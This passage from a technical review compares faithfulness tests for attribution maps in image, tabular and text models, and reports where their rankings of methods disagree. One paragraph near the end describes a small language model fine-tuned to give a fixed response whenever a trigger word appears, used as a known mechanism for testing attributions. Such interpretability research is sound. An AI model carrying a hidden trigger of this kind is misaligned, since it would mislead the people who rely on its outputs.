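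One study compared AOPC with a score that replaces one pixel at a time and correlates each pixel's attribution with the resulting fall in the model's output. This score is close to Sensitivity-1. Across images, its correlation with AOPC in MoRF order was 0.34 for gradient sensitivity and 0.00 for SHAP. The two scores may disagree partly because the MoRF test removed up to 100 pixels together, about a tenth of each image.

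MoRF and LeRF ranked the methods in nearly opposite orders. With the dataset mean as the fill, gradient times input came first under MoRF and last under LeRF. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition, a form of relevance propagation, did best under LeRF. Tomsett and colleagues suggest two reasons:

- The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition give low values to large areas of uniform colour, and replacing these areas with the mean removes little information.
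- The network was more than 99% confident on 59% of the images. LeRF begins with the pixels that gradient times input and SHAP mark as evidence against the class, but removing such evidence can hardly raise a probability that is already close to 1. On the 1,600 images where confidence was at most 80%, both methods beat a random order.

The confidence problem comes from using a probability as the target score, and a logit, which has no upper limit, might have avoided it.

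Gevaert and colleagues (2024), by contrast, found strong negative correlations between the MoRF and LeRF versions of several tests and recommended running only one to save computing time. But they calculated these correlations across images, so the results don't show that both removal orders rank the methods alike. Duan and colleagues compared rankings of methods on nine combinations of network and dataset and never found a strong correlation between MoRF and LeRF, so running only one order risks missing a reversal in the ranking.

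Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, compared how 14 tests rank methods to find redundant tests. They used nine attribution methods and three dummy maps on 2,000 images each from ImageNet and CIFAR-10. They considered two tests potentially redundant if Kendall's rank correlation was above 0.9, which means the tests rank at least 95% of pairs of methods in the same order.

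Two measures of a map's concentration easily passed this threshold, with correlations between 0.94 and 1.0. None of the faithfulness tests did so consistently. On ImageNet, the most strongly correlated pair of faithfulness tests reached 0.82 on ResNet-50 and 0.73 on VGG-16. Both tests correlate attributions with drops in the class probability.

No pair of faithfulness tests was significantly correlated on every network and dataset. This is weaker evidence of disagreement than it sounds, because with so few methods, even a fairly high correlation may not be significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

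Comparing pixel flipping with a test called selectivity isolates the effect of the size of the removed region. Pixel flipping removes single pixels, while selectivity removes square patches. Their scores were significantly correlated on CIFAR-10 (0.79), where the patches were two pixels wide, but not on ImageNet, where the patches were 14 pixels wide.

The dummy maps were random values, an edge filter and a smooth spot in the centre of the image. Stassin and colleagues expected a reliable test to rank all three at the bottom, but no faithfulness test did so on every network and dataset. Pixel flipping and selectivity gave the random map a good rank on ResNet-50. This is a serious failure, and it probably happened because scattered replacements disturb the network wherever they fall. A good rank for the central spot is less clearly a failure, because photographers tend to put their subject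 in the middle, so a map that always highlights the centre may often be roughly right even though it ignores the model.

Two studies from 2026 found more agreement. In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) evaluated 13 methods with 17 scores on models that read documents using text, layout and, in some cases, images. Several faithfulness scores agreed moderately to strongly, but they considered a noise-based version of infidelity unreliable, along with monotonicity, which checks whether adding more important features raises the model's output more. Before scoring the maps, they combined the attributions within each word or image patch, so every method ranked the same units. That may have removed one source of disagreement, but they did not test this.

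*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) proposes a score based on how well a predictor built from the explanations reproduces the original model. With the dataset, model and data split fixed, this score had a rank correlation of 0.452 with a version of Sensitivity-n and 0.433 with infidelity. At correlations of this size, two scores still rank many pairs of methods in opposite orders.

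### Different settings of the same test

The fill value alone changed several of these rankings. In the MoRF test by Tomsett and colleagues, gradient times input came first when the fill was the dataset mean, and SHAP came first when it was random colours. Stassin and colleagues compared black, white and two kinds of random fill on ImageNet. The correlation between the rankings from two fills was sometimes below 0.2 for pixel flipping, but always above 0.85 for selectivity.

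Removing patches may therefore make a ranking less dependent on the fill than removing single pixels. One plausible reason is that a replaced patch hides a whole detail whatever its colour, while scattered pixels hide little, so their effect depends more on how unusual the new values look. But when Blücher and colleagues removed tiles, changing the fill still moved Integrated Gradients from first place to last among three methods.

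Gevaert and colleagues again reached a more optimistic conclusion. These are their correlations on ImageNet between versions of a test with different fills:

| MoRF test | Constant and blur | Constant and random | Blur and random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, single pixels | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Deletion, segments | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Insertion, single pixels | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

They concluded that different fills mostly provide the same information and recommended choosing one suitable fill instead of testing many. These correlations are also across images, so they do not support that advice. An image whose prediction changes easily will score similarly with any fill, even if the fill changes which method scores best. Insertion is also less stable than deletion in the table, while Picard and colleagues found it more stable when they compared rankings of methods.

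### Different images

To measure whether a test ranks methods the same way on every image, Tomsett and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means the ranking is the same for every image, and an alpha of 0 means it varies as if it were random. With two methods and many images, alpha is approximately (2p − 1)², where p is the share of images on which one method beats the other. If one method wins on 85% of the images, alpha is therefore only about 0.49.

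These are the values for the four attribution methods without the edge detector:

| Test | Dataset mean as fill | Random colours as fill |
|---|---|---|
| One pixel at a time | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| MoRF, 20 pixels | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| MoRF, 100 pixels | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| LeRF, 20 pixels | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| LeRF, 100 pixels | 0.23 | 0.28 |

Including the edge detector raised the highest value to 0.48, because MoRF consistently ranked it low. Tomsett and colleagues cite 0.65 as a common minimum for acceptable reliability. They conclude that average scores are a poor guide to which method will be more faithful on a new image.

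The averages were very precise, though, so a new sample of images from the same dataset would probably give the same average ranking, even if the best-scoring method varied from image to image. A developer choosing one method for a whole system can use this ranking, but it is much less informative for explaining a single decision.

Gevaert and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale in 2024. Most of their tests had a low alpha across eight image datasets, and insertion was among the least consistent tests on nearly every dataset. The tests were generally most consistent on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, whose images are small and simple.

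In *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) got more consistent rankings without removing anything. They arranged four photographs in a square, two from the target class, and measured the share of positive attribution that fell on those two. With ResNet-50, alpha was 0.88 for mosaics of cats and sports cars and 0.71 for mosaics from all of ImageNet. With VGG-11, alpha stayed below 0.6.

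This consistency doesn't prove the score is valid. As Fresz and colleagues point out, a method that always highlighted a single pixel in the right photograph would get a perfect score. They also calculated related scores that account for negative attributions, and these usually ranked the methods differently. B-cos, a type of network with built-in explanations, did well on the share of positive attribution but poorly on marking the other photographs as negative, because it produced hardly any negative values.

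### Different models and datasets

Duan and colleagues removed pixels in both MoRF and LeRF order on 13 combinations of network and dataset, which gave 26 test cases. The datasets contained satellite images, food, scenes and ImageNet photographs, and all the networks were convolutional. Duan and colleagues called a rank correlation above 0.8 strong.

| What changed between the rankings | Strong correlations |
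|---|---|
| Network | 2 of 18 |
| Dataset | 5 of 18 |
| Removal order | 0 of 9 |

Both strong correlations between networks came from the same pair, ResNet-18 and Inception-v4 on Food-101. Some methods ranked very differently depending on the network or dataset. In MoRF order on ImageNet, relevance propagation was the worst method on Inception-v4 but did much better on ResNet-18 and VGG-19. Guided backpropagation did very well on VGG-19 with ImageNet but was third from last on the same network with Food-101.

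The threshold of 0.8 is strict for a list of eight methods. If one method moves four places and the others keep their order, the correlation falls to 0.76. Most of these rankings therefore differed by more than a swap of two neighbouring methods, but they may still have had much in common.

Rankings were far more stable during training than across architectures. For a ResNet-18 trained on satellite images, the ranking after 200 passes through the data differed in only one respect from the rankings after 100 and 150 passes. This suggests the large differences between architectures are not just measurement noise, since noise would also have changed the rankings between versions of the same network.

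Duan and colleagues also repeated four of the test cases with ROAD, which fills missing pixels from their neighbours, and again found no strong correlations. They concluded that ROAD is no more consistent than ordinary removal. However, four of the six comparisons between cases changed both the network and the dataset. Rong and colleagues also designed ROAD to make results agree across removal orders, not across networks.

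Even for two closely related methods, the winner can change between datasets. DeepSHAP applies DeepLIFT with many reference inputs. Gevaert and colleagues found that in most tests, DeepSHAP beat DeepLIFT on 60% to 80% of ImageNet photographs. On MNIST, DeepLIFT beat DeepSHAP on most images in almost every test. They used different networks for the two datasets, which may have contributed to the reversal.

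*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on eight networks, including convolutional networks and several kinds of vision transformer, with the same data and test settings. Rankings from convolutional networks did not reliably carry over to transformers. Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, broke down on transformers in which every patch exchanges information with every other. The study's main faithfulness score, a relative of Sensitivity-n, barely separated the methods, so small changes in it could easily reorder them.

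### Combining the rankings into Meta-Rank

Duan and colleagues propose combining all 26 test cases into one ranking, which they call Meta-Rank. For each pair of methods, they take the share P of cases in which the first outranks the second and convert it to log-odds, ln(P / (1 − P)). A method that wins 75% of the cases has log-odds of ln 3, or about 1.1. They then give each method one score, chosen so that the difference between any two methods' scores matches their log-odds as closely as possible.

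| Method | Meta-Rank score |
|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 2.32 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.07 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.08 |
| Gradient | −0.05 |
| Relevance propagation | −0.22 |
| Guided backpropagation | −0.26 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | −0.97 |
| Deconvolution | −3.97 |

Converted back into shares, the differences mean that Gradient times input should beat Integrated Gradients in about 56% of cases, which is close to chance. The gap between Integrated Gradients and Guided Grad-CAM matters more, since Integrated Gradients should win in about 95% of cases.

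Samek and colleagues (2015) and Schulz and colleagues (2020) both found relevance propagation clearly better than the gradient, but the two are almost equal in this table. The earlier studies removed tiles from images and tested a few networks, while Duan and colleagues removed single pixels and tested a wider range of networks.

Meta-Rank makes it harder to pick a favourable test case, but the score depends on which cases it includes. Ten of the 26 cases use satellite images and only four use ordinary scenes, so satellite images have two and a half times as much weight.

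The formula also has no finite value when one method wins every case. Because the rankings vary so much between networks, a method's overall rank is a poor guide to how it will do on any particular network.

### Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM across the tests

Integrated Gradients has strong theoretical support because it satisfies completeness. In the 2017 Sensitivity-n study, it was also good at predicting the effect of removing large sets of features when the networks were small. Its results on photographs have been much worse. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) ran all three families of test in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* and found that Integrated Gradients did poorly on each, while Grad-CAM did well.

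| Test | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Area between LeRF and MoRF, 8×8 tiles, ResNet-50 (Schulz and colleagues, 2020) | 0.401 | 0.536 |
| Sensitivity-n, ImageNet (Zhang and colleagues, 2021) | Low | High |
| Insertion and deletion, ImageNet (Zhang and colleagues, 2021) | Low | High |
| ROAR, CIFAR-10 (Zhang and colleagues, 2021) | No loss of accuracy until 70% removed | Clear loss of accuracy |
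| One missing patch, original ResNet-50 (Hesse and colleagues, 2024) | 0.261 | 0.342 |
| One missing patch, fine-tuned ResNet-50 (Hesse and colleagues, 2024) | 0.255 | 0.236 |

A method that satisfies completeness can still score poorly, because completeness fixes only the sum of the attributions. For model B, the map (0, 6, 2, 1) sums to the correct total of 9 but assigns x1's attribution to x2, which the model does not use. Its AOPC over four removals is 2.8, compared with 6.4 for the true map.

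The shape of the removed region is a likely cause of the gap in ROAR. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) shows images with the top-ranked half of their pixels removed. The object's main features were still visible with Integrated Gradients, but Grad-CAM's smooth maps covered them completely. Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by smoothing their own method's maps. Their method had done slightly worse than Grad-CAM in ROAR before smoothing, and did about equally well afterward.

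Sensitivity-n, insertion and deletion leave the model unchanged, so retraining cannot explain the low scores of Integrated Gradients on these tests. Together they are stronger evidence against the method on photographs than ROAR alone. Noise in the maps may partly explain the low scores. If neighbouring pixels contain nearly the same information but get very different attributions, the sum of attributions over a random set of pixels will poorly predict the fall in the model's score. A smooth map avoids this by giving neighbours similar values.

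Integrated Gradients' second place in Meta-Rank is compatible with its poor rank against smooth maps, because Duan and colleagues removed single pixels and did not include ordinary Grad-CAM or any other smooth map. They did test Guided Grad-CAM, whose maps are much more detailed than those of ordinary Grad-CAM. It came seventh of eight, although it had been one of the best methods when Schulz and colleagues removed tiles.

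Gevaert and colleagues saw a similar split on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and their three datasets of large photographs. Grad-CAM, LIME and other coarse methods scored best on some tests, while DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP and other detailed methods scored best on others. They suggest coarse and detailed maps may need different tests.

Grad-CAM's advantage also depends on the model. In Hesse and colleagues' test, it lost its lead over Integrated Gradients once the network had learned to handle missing patches. Nishankar and colleagues found that Grad-CAM and its relatives scored highest on convolutional networks and most transformers in a test of whether the maps highlighted the inside of a box around the object. A stricter comparison with the object's exact outline showed that they did well largely because the box test was too easy.

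### Where the tests agree

Some apparent contradictions disappear when the settings match. In the 2017 study by Samek and colleagues, deconvolution beat the gradient only when they removed regions of 9×9 or 19×19 pixels. Duan and colleagues removed single pixels and found deconvolution far behind the gradient, as one would expect from the earlier result.

The tests also agree more when the differences between methods are large. Deconvolution's Meta-Rank score implies that it would rank below even the next-worst method in about 95% of cases. On text, LIME ranked first on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency in six of the seven datasets that DeYoung and colleagues tested in 2019. Reversals are more likely between methods with similar scores, such as gradient times input and Integrated Gradients.

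Agreement is less informative when a method and a test perform the same operation. Saifullah and colleagues found that occlusion was the most faithful method overall for their document models. Many faithfulness tests measure nearly the same thing as occlusion, so its success may partly reflect this similarity, as its perfect score on Sensitivity-1 does.

Integrated Gradients scores low on photographs in three tests with different weaknesses, which makes the result more convincing. ROAR changes the model, Sensitivity-n rarely includes the most important pixels, and deletion produces unfamiliar images. But all three can favour smooth maps over detailed ones, so the low scores could mean either that Integrated Gradients describes the network badly or only that it spreads its attributions too unevenly.

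## Which score is right when the correct attribution is known?

Researchers can test a benchmark by running it on a model whose use of each input they already know. If the benchmark ranks a wrong map above a correct one, the benchmark is at fault. Models A and B, the ones used so far, have only four features. Several groups have built larger models that process images, tables or text.

### Why designing the data is not enough

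The easiest way to know the correct attribution is to design a dataset and train an ordinary network on it. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) placed small circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Every class had the same mix of backgrounds, so only the shape could predict the class. They trained four networks, made maps with ten attribution methods, and checked which benchmarks gave the best scores to the maps that best matched the shape.

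ROAD, calculated here as the gap between LeRF and MoRF, agreed with the known shapes much better than Average Drop did. Average Drop multiplies the image by the map and measures how far the class probability falls, so a map that keeps the whole image gets a perfect score. The researchers' own score, ARCC, matched the shapes best. It combines ROAD with measures of a map's stability and compactness. Because the shapes were small, rewarding compact maps may have helped ARCC more here than it would on photographs of large objects.

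Domeniconi and colleagues assume that a network with about 99% accuracy relies on the shape. That accuracy is a good reason to think the network doesn't rely on the background, but we still don't know which part of the shape it uses. If a network recognises squares by one corner, a map that highlights only that corner is correct, even though it matches the full square poorly.

*AttributionLab* illustrates the problem with a network trained on two images, each with one object in the centre and another near the edge. The network classified both images correctly from the edge objects alone, but its accuracy from the central objects was only 50%, the same as guessing. An answer key that marked both objects would therefore have been wrong. An experiment this small proves only that such a failure can happen.

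### A network with weights set by hand

*AttributionLab* therefore sets the network's weights by hand. In its main task, an image contains four patches of different colours on a dark grey background, and the network has to name the colour with the most pixels. About half of the pixels in each patch keep the background colour, so the patches look speckled.

The network first checks every pixel against each colour. For whole numbers, the following formula outputs 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero:

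G(x, i) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

The network recognises the value 5 by subtracting G(x, 5) from G(x, 4), which gives 1 for x = 5 and 0 for any other whole number. Three such checks, one each for red, green and blue, identify a colour exactly. Convolutional layers then count the matching pixels, and each count becomes the logit for its colour.

With this design, the correct attribution of every pixel is known. Each pixel of the winning colour contributes +1, each pixel of the other three colours contributes −1 because it makes a competing colour more probable, and the background contributes 0.

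The researchers also made the network behave unpredictably on unfamiliar inputs, as trained networks do. Extra channels respond to any colour that is neither one of the chosen colours nor the background, and random connections carry their signals into the counting layers. The background is (20, 20, 20), so replacing a pixel with black, (0, 0, 0), activates these channels even though the two colours look almost the same.

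The choice of reference also affected whether some attribution methods passed. The researchers scored each map by its precision, the share of its attribution on relevant pixels, and its recall, the share of the relevant pixels' importance that it captured. They combined the two into an F1 score and required at least 0.5 to pass. Integrated Gradients and occlusion passed with the true background as their reference but failed with a black one. DeepSHAP found the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign.

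### How the removal tests compare with the answer key

The researchers ranked eight attribution methods by their F1 scores and by insertion, deletion and Sensitivity-n, using black as the fill. They then calculated the rank correlation between each test and the answer key, for a network with the unpredictable behaviour and one labelled as lacking it. The correlations they report do not match the rankings printed in the paper's appendix, so the table gives both:

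| Test | Unpredictable, as reported | Predictable, as reported | Unpredictable, from the printed ranks | Predictable, from the printed ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 | 0.42 | −0.36 | 0.76 |
| Deletion | 0.47 | 0.61 | −0.19 | 0.67 |
| Sensitivity-n | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.43 |

Both versions show weaker agreement on the unpredictable network, but on the predictable one the best test is Sensitivity-n according to the reported figures and insertion according to the printed ranks. With only eight methods, a correlation must reach about 0.74 to be significant at the 5% level, so most of these figures are weak evidence.

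A bigger problem with the comparison is that the definition of the correct attribution changed along with the network. The researchers scored the maps against only the winning colour on the unpredictable network, but against all four colours on the predictable one. Scoring against all four favours methods that can also mark evidence against a class. Deletion ranked the eight methods in the same order on both networks, so its entire rise from −0.19 to 0.67 comes from the change in definition.

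If the four-colour ranking is used as the key for both networks, the unpredictable behaviour lowers insertion's correlation from 0.76 to 0.50 and Sensitivity-n's from 0.43 to 0.40, and leaves deletion's at 0.67. This is only a rough correction, because the maps may differ between the networks. The appendix is also inconsistent about whether the predictable network lacked the extra channels. The experiment therefore supports the claim that unfamiliar fills distort insertion, where DeepSHAP fell from first place to last, but it provides little evidence about the other two tests.

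An unfamiliar fill can still distort a ranking, as a change to model B shows. Suppose we add 3·|x1 − x2| to its formula. The new term is zero on all the data, because x1 always equals x2, but it raises the score by 3 when a test removes only one of them. Removing features in the order of the true map now gives scores of 9, 6, 4, 3 and 0, and the false map gives 9, 6, 3, 1 and 0. The AOPC over four removals is now higher for the false map (5.2) than for the true one (4.6), whereas the true map originally scored higher, by 6.4 to 5.8.

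One could object that the altered model does use x2, since changing x2 alone changes the score. Whether a map should reflect behaviour that never occurs on real inputs depends on its purpose. The same objection applies to the colour-counting network, which responds to black pixels even though the answer key leaves that response out. Integrated Gradients with a black reference may therefore fail partly because it describes that response.

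Besides unfamiliar inputs, the way logits convert to probabilities also causes disagreement. Each pixel adds 1 to its colour's logit, so a lead of ten pixels over a single rival gives the winning colour a probability above 99.99%. The probability hardly changes until the lead is nearly gone, then falls sharply. A test that tracks the probability therefore measures how soon removing pixels in the map's order eliminates the lead, while the answer key gives every coloured pixel the same weight.

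In a simpler task, the network counts white pixels and outputs the remainder after division by 30. An ordinary deletion test fails here because removing 30 white pixels leaves the output unchanged. The researchers instead removed one pixel at a time and recorded whether the output changed from the previous step. The output changes exactly when the removed pixel is white, so the adapted tests count the same pixels that the correct attribution marks. They therefore agreed with it almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.94 for insertion, 0.98 for deletion and 1.00 for Sensitivity-n, but this agreement does not validate the ordinary tests.

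### Small models for single behaviours

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built a collection of small models that each isolate one kind of behaviour, as unit tests do for parts of a program. In one model, some features cancel the effect of others, and in another, a feature's weight depends on the value of a second feature. For comparison, they trained ordinary networks on the same data.

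These are the average squared errors of two methods against the known attributions, where lower is better:

| Behaviour | Integrated Gradients, hand-built | Integrated Gradients, trained | Shapley sampling, hand-built | Shapley sampling, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Features that cancel | 0.175 | 0.060 | 0.055 | 0.068 |
| Features that interact | 0.000 | 0.084 | 0.073 | 0.074 |
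| Zero is a meaningful value | 0.000 | 0.345 | 0.000 | 0.218 |

When features cancelled, Shapley sampling was clearly better on the hand-built model, but Integrated Gradients was slightly ahead on the trained networks. When features interacted, Integrated Gradients led on the hand-built model and Shapley sampling led on the trained networks. The differences on the trained networks were small compared with the variation between runs, so the safest reading is that large gaps between methods on hand-built models can disappear on trained ones.

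Lee and colleagues suggest a reason for the result with cancelling features. In their hand-built model, a cancelled feature pushes a hidden unit to zero, where its gradient is also zero, so gradient-based methods assign no attribution to either feature. A trained network probably spreads the cancellation over many units, some of which still pass a gradient back.

The errors on trained networks are hard to interpret because the answer key describes the hand-built model. When features cancel, the trained networks' prediction error was 0.160, larger than the attribution error of either method. Part of each attribution error may therefore arise because the network had not learned the intended rule. When features interact, even the key for a hand-built model depends on how credit is defined. Shapley values divide an interaction between the features involved, so their error of 0.073 may reflect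 a different definition, as with the two correct maps of model A.

Hand-built models are good at exposing software errors. One of the models contains features that raise every class's logit equally and so cannot affect the class probabilities. DeepLIFT should give these features zero attribution, but the version in Captum, a popular library, had an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalisation step that the library applied to the wrong output, and correcting it reduced the error to zero.

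The image experiments show again why a trained network needs a separate check. When backgrounds were balanced across classes, 94–96% of the attribution for a convolutional network was on the foreground object. When certain backgrounds went with certain objects, the share dropped to 50–53%. The network had probably learned to use the background, so the lower share may mean the maps were right.

### Regions that cannot affect the output

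Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, kept the weights of trained networks but cut some of the connections. Their DiFull setting arranges four ImageNet photographs in a square and processes each one separately, with its own final classification layer, so the logit for the class in the top-left photograph cannot depend on the other three. The bottom-right photograph shows the same class, so a method that marks everything resembling the class will wrongly mark that photograph too.

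The score is the share of positive attribution that falls on the permitted photograph. A perfect map scores 1 and an evenly spread one scores 0.25. Rao and colleagues made 2,000 maps per method on VGG-11 and ResNet-18:

- The gradient, guided backpropagation, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients scored almost perfectly, because the gradient for a disconnected photograph is exactly zero.
- Occlusion also did very well, since covering a disconnected photograph changes nothing.
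- RISE was accurate on about half of the images and noisy on the rest, because its random masks often hide permitted and forbidden pixels together.
- Grad-CAM marked both photographs of the same class. It averages the gradient over all positions to get one weight per channel, so it cannot tell which of the two the network used. Dividing the attribution equally between them would give a score of 0.5.

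This is a definite error by Grad-CAM, which outperformed Integrated Gradients in the degradation test by Schulz and colleagues. The two results are compatible because DiFull doesn't measure how a map divides attribution within the permitted photograph. On model B, a similar check would test only whether x2 receives zero. The map (1, 0, 5, 3) would pass, although it ranks the most important feature third.

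Maps can also look better because they explain less of the network. When Rao and colleagues used an ordinary network with access to all four photographs, Integrated Gradients at the pixel level put positive attributions almost as often outside the right photograph as inside it. It did about as well as Grad-CAM when applied to the last convolutional layer, where Grad-CAM normally works. Smoothing the pixel-level maps also closed the gap on VGG-11, but slightly lowered the DiFull score by spreading attribution across the borders. Some smoothing that improves a method's ROAR score can therefore lower its DiFull score.

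*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) extended the study to seven networks and found similar trends. It added layer-wise relevance propagation, which did best overall with one set of rules but was very sensitive to the choice of rules. The method scored almost perfectly on DiFull, but it can produce different relevance maps for two networks that compute the same function in different ways. One could therefore rewrite the DiFull network to send relevance into the disconnected photographs without changing any output.

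### Randomising the weights

Parameter randomisation tests whether an attribution map changes when the network's parameters are randomised, so it doesn't require knowing the correct attribution. Adebayo and colleagues randomised Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, in 17 stages from the output down to the input, and separately randomised one layer at a time. The maps from the gradient and Grad-CAM changed, while those from guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM stayed almost the same. Guided backpropagation nonetheless outscored Integrated Gradients in the degradation test by Schulz and colleagues.

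One reason may be that objects' edges matter to most networks. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single convolutional layer and showed that the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby units are active. That pattern changes at an edge, so edges show up in the map even if the weights are random. Removing edges from a photograph will often lower the target score, whether the map highlights them because of what the network learned or only because they are in the picture.

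Ranking the features by how often they match the label is an extreme case in the four-feature example, because the ranking does not depend on the model at all. Its AOPC over four removals is still 4.6 on model A, the best possible, and 5.8 on model B, where the best is 6.4. The ranking would therefore do well in a degradation test on either model, but comparing the two models would show that it is the same for both.

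Passing the randomisation check proves little, since a map of random numbers generated from the weights would also pass. Failing it is more informative, especially when every layer is random. If only the upper layers are random, a correct map may still highlight the same shapes, because the trained lower layers still detect them.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of them. On a handwritten zero, guided backpropagation still gave positive values to most of the digit, as if the network had learned what a zero looks like. DiFull does not detect this, because guided backpropagation keeps its attributions inside the one photograph that can affect the output.

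### Which conclusions carry over to trained networks

A failure on a hand-built model disproves any claim that a method or benchmark works for all models of that kind, but it doesn't show how often the failure happens in practice. *AttributionLab* presents its own test this way and does not treat a pass as proof of faithfulness. Its networks have conventional layers, and one has 675,033 parameters, but training would be unlikely to produce that network's exact checks for single colours.

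For deletion, insertion and Sensitivity-n, the warning about unfamiliar fills also applies to trained networks, because they too behave erratically on altered images. The correlations with the answer key don't carry over to trained networks, since they come from eight methods on one artificial task. The ranking of attribution methods doesn't carry over reliably either, as the XAI-Units results show. Exact zeros are safer to rely on, because a map that credits an input with no path to the output is wrong however the network got its weights.

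ROAR is harder to validate in this way because retraining replaces the hand-set weights. The new network may solve the task differently, so the known attribution no longer applies to the network that ROAR measures. ROAR's own test with 16 features avoided this problem only because it checked which features contain information about the label. A model such as B can therefore prove that ROAR sometimes scores a wrong map above the correct one, but no hand-built model can establish that ROAR's retrained networks use the same features as the original.

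Some researchers try to combine a known mechanism with a realistic model. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes methods that compile a simple program into a network's weights, and others that enforce a chosen mechanism while a conventional network trains. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt. In the version that did this most reliably, removing one word at a time put all of the attribution on the trigger, while Shapley sampling put 67% there and Integrated Gradients 4%. In a version that responded less reliably, no method put more than 8% on the trigger. The task suits word removal particularly well because removing the trigger changes the response. Another method could score best if the mechanism were spread over several words.

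## How should a comparison be chosen, run and reported?

When two tests rank the same maps differently, one may be inaccurate, or they may measure different things. More images or more random sets can resolve a disagreement caused by noise. More sampling would not resolve the disagreement on model A, where Sensitivity-1 ranks the occlusion map higher and Sensitivity-3 ranks the Shapley map higher, because those scores are exact.

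Tomsett and colleagues treated agreement between tests as a sign of reliability. This makes sense only if the tests are meant to measure the same thing, and Shanklin and colleagues argue that most faithfulness tests are meant to measure different things.

### What a test takes a map to claim

Shanklin and colleagues describe each test by which altered inputs it compares with the original, what it counts as a good response from the model, and how it combines the results.

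| Test | Altered inputs | Good response | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random changes of a chosen kind | The score changes by the predicted amount | Average |
| Sensitivity-n | Random sets of n features removed | The score falls more for sets with larger attributions | Correlation |
| AOPC | Top-ranked sets of increasing size removed | The score falls | Average |
| Comprehensiveness | One selected set removed | The score falls | None needed |
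| Sufficiency | Everything except the selected set removed | The score stays high | None needed |

AOPC and comprehensiveness differ only in which sets of features they remove. The prediction gap on important features instead adds noise to the top-ranked features and counts any change in the score, up or down. If a map's top-ranked feature lowers the score, disturbing it would improve the map's result on this test but worsen it on AOPC.

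The framework covers only tests that keep the model fixed. It excludes ROAR, which changes the model as well as the inputs.

Readers can interpret the same attribution map as different claims about the model. One reader may take (3, 3, 2, 1) as a prediction of how far the score falls when each feature is missing, another as an order of importance, and a third as a way to pick the top two features. Shanklin and colleagues therefore call faithfulness "incompletely specified". Faithfulness requires an explanation's claim about the model to be accurate, but what that claim is depends on how people use the explanation.

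They also argue that the tests are not just different attempts to measure one quantity, because their framework reproduces each test's rankings exactly. This is less convincing, because a faulty measure can also follow an exact formula, as a bathroom scale does when it always reads two kilos too high. They do accept that some choices, such as the fill value, could be either part of the claim or a source of error.

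### Three tests with three winners

Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness are rank-non-equivalent, meaning that any two of them can rank the same pair of attribution maps in opposite orders. Their proof uses a single model with four binary features.

The model scores 20 when every feature is 1. Setting one feature to 0 lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. If only two features are left at 1, features 1 and 2 give a score of 1, features 2 and 3 give 7, features 3 and 4 give 6, and features 1 and 4 give 5. Infidelity here removes one feature at a time, and the other two tests select each map's top two features.

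| Map | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The map (12, 3, 2, 1) perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature but comes last on the other two tests. Its top two features, 1 and 2, retain only 1 of the 20 points by themselves, which gives it the worst sufficiency. Removing features 3 and 4 leaves only features 1 and 2 and so loses 19 points, which gives the map that ranks 3 and 4 highest the best comprehensiveness.

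Naming the test does not fully specify the claim either. If comprehensiveness used only the top feature of each map, the scores would be 12, 3 and 2, and the map that ranked last would move to first place.

### Are some tests simply unreliable?

Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) conclude in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* that current fidelity tests are too unreliable for real use. They trained decision trees on synthetic images of circles, squares and crosses. A tree predicts by checking one pixel after another, so they built a map from the pixels it checked and expected every test to give that map a perfect score.

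On images with black backgrounds, a correlation test similar to Sensitivity-n averaged 0.79 and AOPC averaged 0.22. With textured backgrounds, the correlation test's average fell to 0.30 and average infidelity rose from 6 to about 86 million, while AOPC hardly changed.

These results are weaker evidence than they seem. The tree's structure shows which pixels it checked, but the researchers took the size of each attribution from the impurity criterion, which measures how well a check sorts the training images. That may not match how much the prediction changes when the pixel is missing, so even an accurate removal test could give the map an imperfect correlation. A perfect map also needn't have an AOPC of 1, because the highest possible AOPC depends on the model. The decline on textured backgrounds is more worrying, although it may be partly because the researchers trained a separate tree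 for each type of background.

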